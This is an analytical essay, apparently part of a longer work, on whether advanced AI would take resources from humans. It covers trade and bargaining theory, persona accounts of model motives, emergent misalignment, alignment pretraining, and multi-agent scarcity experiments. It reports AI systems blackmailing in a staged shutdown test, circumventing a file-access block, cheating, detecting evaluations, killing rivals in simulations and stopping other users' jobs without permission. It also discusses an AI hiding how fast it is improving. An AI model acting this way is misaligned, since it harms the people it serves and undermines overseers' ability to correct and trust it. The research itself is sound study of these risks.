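The most obvious alternative to taking something is buying it. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 post republished by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The country of Freedonia can make 10 hot dogs in 6 hours or 15 buns in 4 hours. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

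Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia has worked only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up 1.5, so both gain at any exchange rate in between. If Freedonia became 100 times more productive at both, those ratios wouldn't change, and both could still gain from trade. People who expect humans to keep trading with much more capable AI are right that a productivity gap doesn't by itself remove the gains from trade.

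Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee anybody a living wage. A Sylvanian who works ten hours makes 10 hot dogs, which he can trade for at most 22.5 buns, however rich Freedonia gets. Without trade, he would make 15 buns in the same time. If his family needs 30 buns, they go hungry even with trade.

A country that could feed itself before trade can refuse to trade and carry on as before only if it keeps its fields. The example of trade between Freedonia and Sylvania includes hours of work but not land. If Freedonians bid up the rent on Sylvania's fields to grow something more profitable, a Sylvanian tenant could lose his livelihood even though his skills hadn't changed. Yudkowsky uses horses as an example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but most owners no longer found the work worth the cost of feeding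 them, and horses had no pasture of their own to live on.

Ricardo's result also does not show that trading beats taking the land. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work per round. Suppose Freedonia would save five hours per round by farming Sylvania's fields itself. Conquest would then save four more hours per round than trade, and if the war took 100 hours of Freedonia's labour, Freedonia would make up those hours in 25 rounds. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the trade was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

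Sylvania could offer to rent out the fields. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that because a war destroys something, there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer to it. Suppose a territory is worth 100, the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning it in a war, and the fighting would do damage worth 2 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker. The stronger side can expect 93 from fighting and the weaker side −15. Any deal that gives the stronger side between 93 and 100 is better than war for both, but it leaves the weaker side with at most 7.

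Fearon also explained why sides fail to reach such deals. Each side may know its own strength better than the other does and have a reason to exaggerate it. A deal may also break down if the balance of power is shifting. If an AI could win half of its conflicts with humans now and 95% of them in ten years, it would have little reason to honour today's terms later, and humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight early. An AI that foresaw their reaction would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving. Courts solve this problem between people because they are stronger than either party. Humans and a superior AI would need something similar, such as other AI systems with their own interest in seeing contracts kept.

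Cooperation is more likely when each side does something the other can't easily replace. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and rarely attack the young, though they would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues found in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys and 25% when alone. AI systems currently depend on people even more heavily, because people mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines. That gives a sensible AI a strong reason not to harm us, but the reason would weaken as robots learned to do those jobs.

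### Avoidance and indifference

An AI might also find it easier to go around people than to remove them, as we do with jellyfish. Greater ability doesn't by itself make this more or less likely, because it makes both options easier. Suppose avoiding people takes an AI 1 unit of effort a year and removing them would take 50 units once. Over more than 50 years, removal takes less effort in total. If the AI becomes ten times more capable and both figures fall to a tenth, the threshold is still 50 years.

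How far ahead the AI looks and how much room it needs matter more. An AI that expected to leave Earth within a decade would have little reason to remove anyone. One that planned for a million years and cared nothing for us might think even a small yearly nuisance justified the effort. It would also have to consider the chance of failure, since humans have nuclear weapons and could switch off the power grid. That risk keeps C high for as long as the AI depends on machinery we can reach.

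People have no feelings about most species, and most species get by. But counting the survivors overstates the odds that a far more capable mind would also leave us alone, because the count leaves out the species we drove extinct, and most of the rest don't need what we need. Where needs overlap, indifference has been very destructive. A 2019 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, ranked changes in the use of land and sea as the largest cause of nature's recent decline. A company that clears forest for palm oil can wipe out a population of orangutans without anyone involved disliking orangutans.

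People who base their predictions on human wars tend to look for hostility, so they can miss this kind of harm, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI. Such harm would satisfy step 4 without anything we would recognise as a conflict, and only some restraint in the AI's own values (step 5) would protect us.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky's 2024 post argues against the claim, which Svedic had also made, that an AI would find plenty of room away from us. Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep Earth alive, and so give up that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to pay.

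Humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because an AI could probably use it to produce more of what it valued than humans could offer in return. Yudkowsky compares such an offer to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to him, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

A mind that looked for resources beyond Earth might still not leave us alone. *On eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light years away. For a mind that wanted matter and energy for computing, the nearest rich source would be the Sun, which we need to survive.

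This is a good reply to the claim that a large solar system guarantees our safety. It doesn't show that an AI would take the sunlight, because Yudkowsky's conclusion is explicitly about superintelligences that don't care about us. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, quoted that condition and agreed with the conclusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already argued that an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare us.

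The arithmetic supports Christiano on this point. A mind that spent one trillionth of the Sun's output on people would give them about 380 terawatts, which is too little to keep the whole Earth lit but some 19 times as much power as humanity uses today. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every human body, at 100 watts each. He uses this to argue that if an AI cared about us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, but it also means that the AI would need to care only a little.

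After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million for the repairs, more than two million times the sum in the analogy, because he cared about the cathedral. An AI's faint concern might likewise be for something in particular other than humans living as they choose. It could prefer a small, well-kept collection of humans, or creatures that it found similar but more convenient.

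AIs that cared about Earth might also trade for its sunlight. Yudkowsky expects that even if most superintelligences were easygoing, at least one would want all the sunlight, because a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. But that unrestrained AI would have to share the solar system with the others. If AIs that cared about Earth controlled a millionth of the Sun's output, they would have about 2,200 times as much sunlight as Earth receives. They could trade some of it for Earth's share, provided the AIs traded with each other and none was strong enough to take everything.

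The fraction of 4.5 ten-billionths also applies only after an AI has built collectors all around the Sun. While it was still gathering what it needed on Earth, sparing people would mean giving up a much larger share of what it could reach, or expanding more slowly. An AI that would willingly leave us the sunlight later might not accept that loss or delay at the start.

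## What AI systems learn to want from their training

How much an AI would care about people, or about its own survival, depends on its training. Judging only by where human motives come from, a machine seems unlikely to share them. But a language model learns from human writing, and may have picked up some of the writers' motives from it. Aliens who have never read our books couldn't acquire our motives this way. Someone who predicts a chatbot's behaviour by imagining a person may therefore be partly right, but this is no reason to expect the method to work for minds in general.

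Developers train these models in stages, and each stage rewards something different, so each could instil a different motive.

### What predicting people teaches

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a story to show that a network can't predict text well without keeping track of what the characters want and believe. A model that had gone through only pretraining helped write the story. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper calls the characters that a network learns to simulate "personas".

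Pretraining rewards the network for guessing the next words, whoever is speaking, and it gains nothing if David gets the job. So it helps to separate three things that people run together when they say that a model "has" a human motive:

- The model represents the motive. It uses information about ambition, say, to predict what ambitious people do.
- The model acts the motive out. It behaves ambitiously while it plays an ambitious character, and stops when the character changes.
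- The motive drives the model. It seeks advantage in all sorts of situations, including those where its role and instructions point the other way.

Pretraining directly rewards a model only for representing text well. Heylighen calls the human values that models pick up from text "acquired preferences", as opposed to the "inherent values" of living things. The wording of a request triggers these preferences, and they have no effect outside the conversation. If a chatbot writes that a question makes it anxious, its network doesn't change, so the next user gets the same model.

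He also expects the acquired preferences to be decent. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation, because few authors approve of murder. But the likely continuation depends on the preceding text, and approval becomes much more likely if the speaker is a hired killer in a crime novel. David's behaviour was unkind, but it was a plausible way to continue the story.

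Heylighen's point about persistence is stronger, because a preference that appears only when the text prompts it is not much like a drive. Such a preference may last longer in an AI agent, though. An agent that works on one job for a week keeps a record of what it has done and rereads it as it works, so a motive that enters the record early can affect everything it does afterward.

### The assistant as a character

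Marks and colleagues argue that training a model to be an assistant mostly selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story.

The evidence includes slips that nobody would have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did.

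The persona account may also explain emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code, for example, later expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training changes the network's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose the network starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is careful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. A careful assistant slips a security hole into ordinary code once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example of insecure code then raises the chance of malice to about 83%, and a second raises it above 99.9%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the chance would have stayed at 1%. Adding such a request to the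 training examples does prevent the wider misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as updating of this kind.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the network's representations from before the harmful training to measure how close each test question was to the average harmful training example. After the training, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. They also found no general "misalignment direction" inside the networks that carried over from one misaligned model to another. On this view, harmful training corrupts a model's answers to prompts similar to the training examples, without giving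 it a persona that is malicious everywhere.

Marks and colleagues can point to a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which researchers strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour by turning a pattern of internal activity up or down. The same pattern is active when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. However, Marks and colleagues admit that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their account.

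If the persona account is broadly right, the claim that AI minds would resemble ours becomes somewhat more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the idea of vengeful AI workers, but Marks and colleagues think that a network could model the Assistant as a character who resents its treatment, and so produce vengeful sabotage, whether or not anything in the machine feels wronged. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, whereas an alien's most dangerous traits might be ones that humans have no words for.

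Developers can try to choose a model's character. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's constitution*, a document it published in January 2026 and wrote mainly for Claude to read. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it is neither the robot of science fiction nor a digital human. A Claude model can run as many copies at once and may keep no memory between conversations, so Anthropic asks it to work out what continuity means for something like itself instead of assuming that it must feel what a person would. Anthropic warns that if Claude adopted human anxieties about survival without checking whether they apply, it might act out of something like existential dread. The company would prefer "a mind that isn't operating from scarcity or threat".

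Anthropic's description of Claude's intended character warns the model against mirror-imaging, because Claude might assume that it is like humans. The company says that parts of Claude's actual character will probably not fit the description. Marks and colleagues think such a document can help create the character it describes. Traits such as being comfortable with being switched off seldom appear in fiction, so a network has few examples to learn from unless somebody writes them.

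### Stories about hostile machines

The text the network was trained on includes many examples of AIs that are uncomfortable with being switched off. Researchers at Anthropic wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and had the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard example in writing about AI disasters, and the network apparently produced it as the sort of secret goal an AI would have. People who projected their own drives onto machines may therefore have written text from which machines learn how to behave.

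Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first got ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about hostile non-human minds. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in the third model's documents and resisted it in the fourth's.

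Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them contrary to what developers would want, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. In a scenario that drew on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the scenarios that came from articles, but none of those that came from a textbook. These are the shares of harmful choices before any training as an assistant:

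| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs that give in | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs that resist | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI made the models choose worse, and stories of well-behaved AIs made them choose better by a much larger margin. Extra stories of badly behaved AIs made no difference on the textbook scenarios, so adding such stories doesn't always make a model more dangerous.

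The differences shrank but did not vanish after the researchers gave all four models the same assistant training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra good examples. The model given extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can correct a fault more easily if the model has seen many examples of it.

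The models were small and chose between two written options, so the study measured what they predict an AI assistant would do. It did not test whether they would act that way with real tools. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) extended the test, using a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Between pretraining and later training, researchers gave one version 230,000 documents from the same collection about well-behaved AIs, another 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third none. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training. On the original scenarios, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less. In conversations that tested for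 deception and other faults, the two versions given documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average.

OpenAI suggests that stories about either good or bad AI behaviour may make AI misbehaviour more prominent for the model. Both kinds affected answers about situations like those in the stories but had little lasting effect on other answers.

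The AI Futures Project has an obvious stake in whether scenarios like its own *AI 2027* bring about what they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that later training shapes a model much more than stories do. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude read fake documents saying that Claude constantly games its scoring. The model then gamed its scoring more often, but even simple further training of its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also notes that Claude seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, which most internet authors and most fictional robots lack.

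Anthropic's own results give stories a larger role. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company traced Claude's blackmail of a fictional executive, in a staged shutdown test, to science fiction in the training data. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve Claude's results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs did improve its behaviour, although this material was nothing like the tests.

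Much of the disagreement may come from OpenAI and Anthropic using different documents. Anthropic's documents explained a character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described particular choices. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether such effects survive later training, and notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. This could be a problem for stories whose point is that the AI did not seize power.

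### What rewards for solving tasks could add

In reinforcement learning on tasks, software scores the model by checking whether its program runs or its answer is correct. If each attempt at fixing a bug has a 20% chance of success, a model that makes up to ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time, so training favours persistence. If a locked file keeps the model from reaching the answer, training will also favour getting round the lock, unless the developers penalise it.

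Heylighen's view that people select AI systems for pleasing them fits training on users' ratings. It fits less well when an automatic checker scores the work, because the checker rewards only the result and flattery has no effect.

The AI Futures Project expects this stage to shape AI goals more and more. It mentions a Replit coding agent that edited a critical file despite instructions not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. The group predicts that training on many hard tasks will produce an AI that likes succeeding and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. The group admits that this risks anthropomorphising, but persistence and a weak response to prohibitions would be enough for its argument.

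In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a stronger version of this argument. It holds that because power helps with nearly every task, a model trained on enough tasks will learn to seek power in general, and will inevitably seek it at our expense. Amodei disputes that this is inevitable. He says the argument assumes a mind with one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from pretraining, and later training can teach them how to go about a task as well as what to achieve. He also rejects the view that nothing can go wrong because nobody gave the machine a bad impulse, pointing out that models have already deceived, schemed and cheated in tests.

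Amodei's objection to the single goal is a good one, and it resembles Thorstad's reason for leaving the bank alone. But the range of human motives includes some unpleasant ones. Amodei himself suggests that a model might seek power because of its personality, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals.

The mixture of motives might also become less varied as reinforcement learning takes up a larger part of training. The AI Futures Project expected its share of computing to rise from between 1% and 10% to about half by 2026, and thinks its influence on values will rise too, though it knows of no formal argument for the link. Marks and colleagues report that their persona account didn't seem to predict behaviour any worse after developers greatly expanded later training in 2025. Both views are impressions, but OpenAI's experiment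 provides some data. On nearly all the conversational tests, the models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, even without safety training, which doesn't support the pessimistic view. Part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising what a good answer looks like, and o4-mini is a small model by current standards.

The effects of different training stages can also combine. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had decided that it was a "bad person". When the researchers instead invited it to cheat, because that would help them understand the tasks, the wider misbehaviour went away. The rewards taught the model to cheat, but it presumably learned from human writing that someone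 who cheats against instructions is probably bad in other ways.

Reinforcement learning can produce goals without a human example to copy. Networks that started from random numbers and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so whatever steers them towards winning is not a persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a milder case, in which a chatbot trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The system as a whole would steer towards attention even though none of its characters wanted it.

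### Telling a role from a drive

A researcher can study what a model prefers by offering it options in pairs and checking whether its choices fit a single ranking. A model that chose at random would produce a consistent ranking about 12% of the time with five options, and about one time in ten million with ten. Consistent choices among many options therefore show that the answers are systematic, but the model could be playing a role. An actor playing Scrooge would consistently rank everything by money, even if he cared little about money himself.

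Consistent answers can also reflect quirks of wording. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does but answered "no" before correcting itself, apparently because it tends to answer "no" to such simple questions. A question about whether a model wants to survive could trigger a similar habit. Tice and colleagues guarded against this by putting each scenario in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

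Marks and colleagues tried measuring a model's preferences without asking about them. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. Heads led to a simple problem about dice, which the model tends to choose, and tails led to a program for poisoning a city's water, which it avoids. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 variants. Before its later training, the same model gave each side about 50%.

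This suggests that the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond its own lines, since the model was writing the user's words, but training against harmful content could produce the same result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refuses to continue a plain list of instructions for making anthrax, even when the text has no user or assistant. A test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model usually prefers, would distinguish a general preference from an aversion to poison.

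Models show few signs of wanting anything outside conversations. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. If a hidden agent were using the Assistant as a mask, one might expect to see more of that agent outside conversations.

Models' descriptions of themselves carry some information. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked models to rate how harmful they were. Misaligned models trained on trivia averaged 0.62, and those trained on code averaged 0.36. On related questions, such as whether they were good or evil, models without the harmful training averaged 0.04. So a model's account of itself can change with its training. But a model playing a character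 could also describe that character accurately, so these ratings can't show whether a motive would persist if the model took on a different role.

Self-preservation shows what better tests would look like:

| If the model | After a change of role | When protecting itself lowers its score |
|---|---|---|
| represents self-preservation | It still predicts that threatened characters will protect themselves | It goes for the score |
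| acts self-preservation out | It protects itself as a threatened AI, and stops when the new role is a program content to retire | It does whatever the character would do |
| is driven by self-preservation | It protects itself in any role | It often gives up some of the score |

Researchers could also test for a drive inside the network. A drive would be more plausible if a pattern linked to self-preservation were active while the model translated a recipe, and if weakening that pattern changed the model's behavior in unrelated tasks. A drive should also last through further training on other things, and the effects of OpenAI's documents mostly did not.

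All of these tests assume that the model treats the situation as real. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that some of Anthropic's tests were tests. When researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it acted as if it were not being tested, it behaved worse. A model could behave consistently well in every situation examiners tried and still behave differently with everyone else.

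An agent that plays an ambitious character for a month, with access to money and servers, could compete for them as effectively as one that is actually ambitious. The difference matters more when developers try to correct the behavior. They may be able to replace a character by changing its instructions or giving the network a better one to play, but a drive that came from the training rewards might reappear in the new character.

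## How AI agents behave when resources run short

Researchers have recently put language models into simulated worlds without enough resources for everyone. These experiments bear on step 4, whether an agent takes or shares, and step 5, whether anything holds it back. They have little bearing on step 3, because the researchers create the shortage. The results depend heavily on the prompt, the text that describes the situation and the possible actions to the model.

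### Two agents and no food

Sugarscape is a 1996 computer model in which simple agents with fixed rules search a grid for food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) replaced the fixed rules with language models. The grid is 30 by 30 squares, and each agent has a store of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put 1, and reproducing 150, while reaching a food source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages to their neighbours, give them energy, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt listed these rules but gave the agents no goal and didn't tell them to survive.

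When food was plentiful, agents running on one small model reproduced without being told to. In larger groups where agents could also share and attack, GPT-4o agents often gave energy away and occasionally killed each other.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of trials. One attacker wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." An agent that stood still would last about 20 turns, and one that killed its neighbour at once would last about 40. It would die either way, but it could see only the nearest squares, so it couldn't tell that the whole grid lacked food.

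The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct rather than from playing a game. But the new sentence did not change the energy, the rules or the danger. GPT-4o's change fits at least as well with the model inferring what kind of scene the prompt describes and continuing it accordingly.

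The samples are also small. The reported rates and averages are consistent with six trials per model, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence for the paper's suggestion that larger models are more aggressive is even weaker, since GPT-4.1 never attacked and the smaller Gemini did.

In another experiment, the agents were given the goal of collecting treasure in the north within 20 steps. Nearly every model went straight for it when the path was safe. When a lethal poison zone lay in the way, GPT-4o and three smaller models went ahead in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task. However, the prompt warned that an agent stepping into the poison would die soon, and a dead agent could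 not collect the treasure, so turning back may have been a sensible reading of the task. The models that went ahead got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them.

### Sharing something that grows back

Other experiments give agents a resource that renews itself if they leave enough of it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built one such simulation, GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good.

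Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left will double back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and the agents empty it that month.

Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to the models to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. The 13 models in their main results are now old, and eight of them never made a resource last the full 12 months, whether it was fish, pasture or clean river water. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs.

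The agents' failures look more like miscalculation than greed. Adding a note that told each agent how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock made the resource last four months longer on average. Preventing the agents from talking raised overuse by 22%. The researchers also induced competition by adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. This cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33%, though in one run the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

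*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a version in which one agent has the right to seize everything left in the pool. It also mentions experiments in which agents preserved a resource better after researchers had them explicitly consider future consequences.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a more recent successor, compares scarcity directly with plenty. Four copies of a model shared an electricity reserve, and the researchers varied only how fast it refilled. Each agent produced surplus power by day and needed power at night. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going for the whole run and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later capacity for the whole group. It didn't tell agents to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

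The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy, apart from a slight dip in some Gemini runs. When it could replace at most 9.2, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The decline speeds up because a nearly empty reserve refills more slowly. The reserve replaces 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day when it holds 30, half its capacity, but only about 5 when it holds 10.

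Yet the shortage was mild. Each agent could have covered its share of the gap by using about half a kilowatt-hour less each night, a cut of roughly 5%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested agents would do. If they valued each later round 5% less than the one before, they would preserve the reserve in every condition, because they would need it later. If they valued each later round 10% less, they would drain it during scarcity, much as the language models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve, and they behaved as though they were also impatient. The researchers can't say whether the cause was weak planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refilled, or a failure to coordinate. Giving the models more room to reason greatly reduced the damage for Gemini, but didn't help GPT or Grok.

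This result supports part of the forecast that AI agents would compete for resources. Copies of a model with no hostility and a modest goal can still use up a resource they all need, and people who shared it would lose their supply too. The result gives less support to the idea that AI agents would be calculating rivals, since better calculation would have led them to use less.

### Bad results without rivalry

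Seven electric cars that arrive together at two chargers can cause a jam even if none is trying to beat the others. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this problem with seven agents and a resource that had room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and the resource overloaded if too many tried.

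In the simplest population, each agent decided whether to try to use the resource by tossing a weighted coin, so with room for two of the seven, it tried two-sevenths of the time. More sophisticated populations used several different language models, adjusted their behaviour by trial and error, and finally sorted themselves into groups under a rule Johnson had programmed. When there was room for less than about half the agents, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads. When there was room for more than half, the sophisticated populations did better and almost never overloaded the resource. The switch also happened near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

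This happens because agents with similar habits act together. Swings in total demand grow with the sum of the squares of the group sizes. That sum is 7 for seven independent agents, 19 for groups of three, three and one, and 49 for a single group of seven. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two whenever all three try to use it at once, but it fits easily into one with room for four.

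Johnson's models varied in "intelligence" only in a loose sense. They had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they only predicted the next number in a list of past demand. The coin-tossers also had an advantage because they started with the right odds for the size of the resource. Johnson cites a separate experiment by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones at the same game.

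The paper also reports that some individual agents benefit from the overloads. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful type won 84% of the time, while the resource overloaded in about 92% of rounds. But the scoring gives a point to any agent that holds back during an overload, so these winners mostly scored by staying away rather than by seizing the resource.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which current models failed at a choice where a little more selfishness would have helped everyone. Nine agents each had one last chance to finish a job, using either server A, which had room for six jobs, or server B, which had room for two. All nine saw the same evidence that A had recovered from a failure. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and two of OpenAI's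 models sent nearly every request to A, so six jobs succeeded and B stood idle.

If the other eight agents chose A, the ninth would have had a two-thirds chance of a place there and a certain place at B. So if the agents had been self-interested and had predicted each other's choices accurately, at least one would have chosen B. The agents hadn't been in contact and didn't know how many others remained, but even when the researchers told Haiku that there were nine, it chose A every time.

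Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for, which helped some models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 completed jobs to about 7.4 out of a possible 8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 4.9 to 7.4. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol did worse than with no number at all. The different numbers gave identical agents a reason to act differently, much as ownership does for animals in the hawk-dove game. Haiku and the other OpenAI model still nearly always chose A.

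Agents that work for different people face a further problem because their users want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a full clinic calendar, and group bookings or food orders. Each setting had some limit that meant not everyone could get everything they wanted.

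In the computing test, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight, and the budget couldn't cover them all. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen.

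Some behaviour did look like competition. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues also used Sonnet 5 to judge whether the agents had permission, and they didn't check its judgements against human ones. Runs where agents interfered with other users' jobs without permission usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where they didn't. Stopping someone else's unimportant job can free up money for an important one, even if its owner would object.

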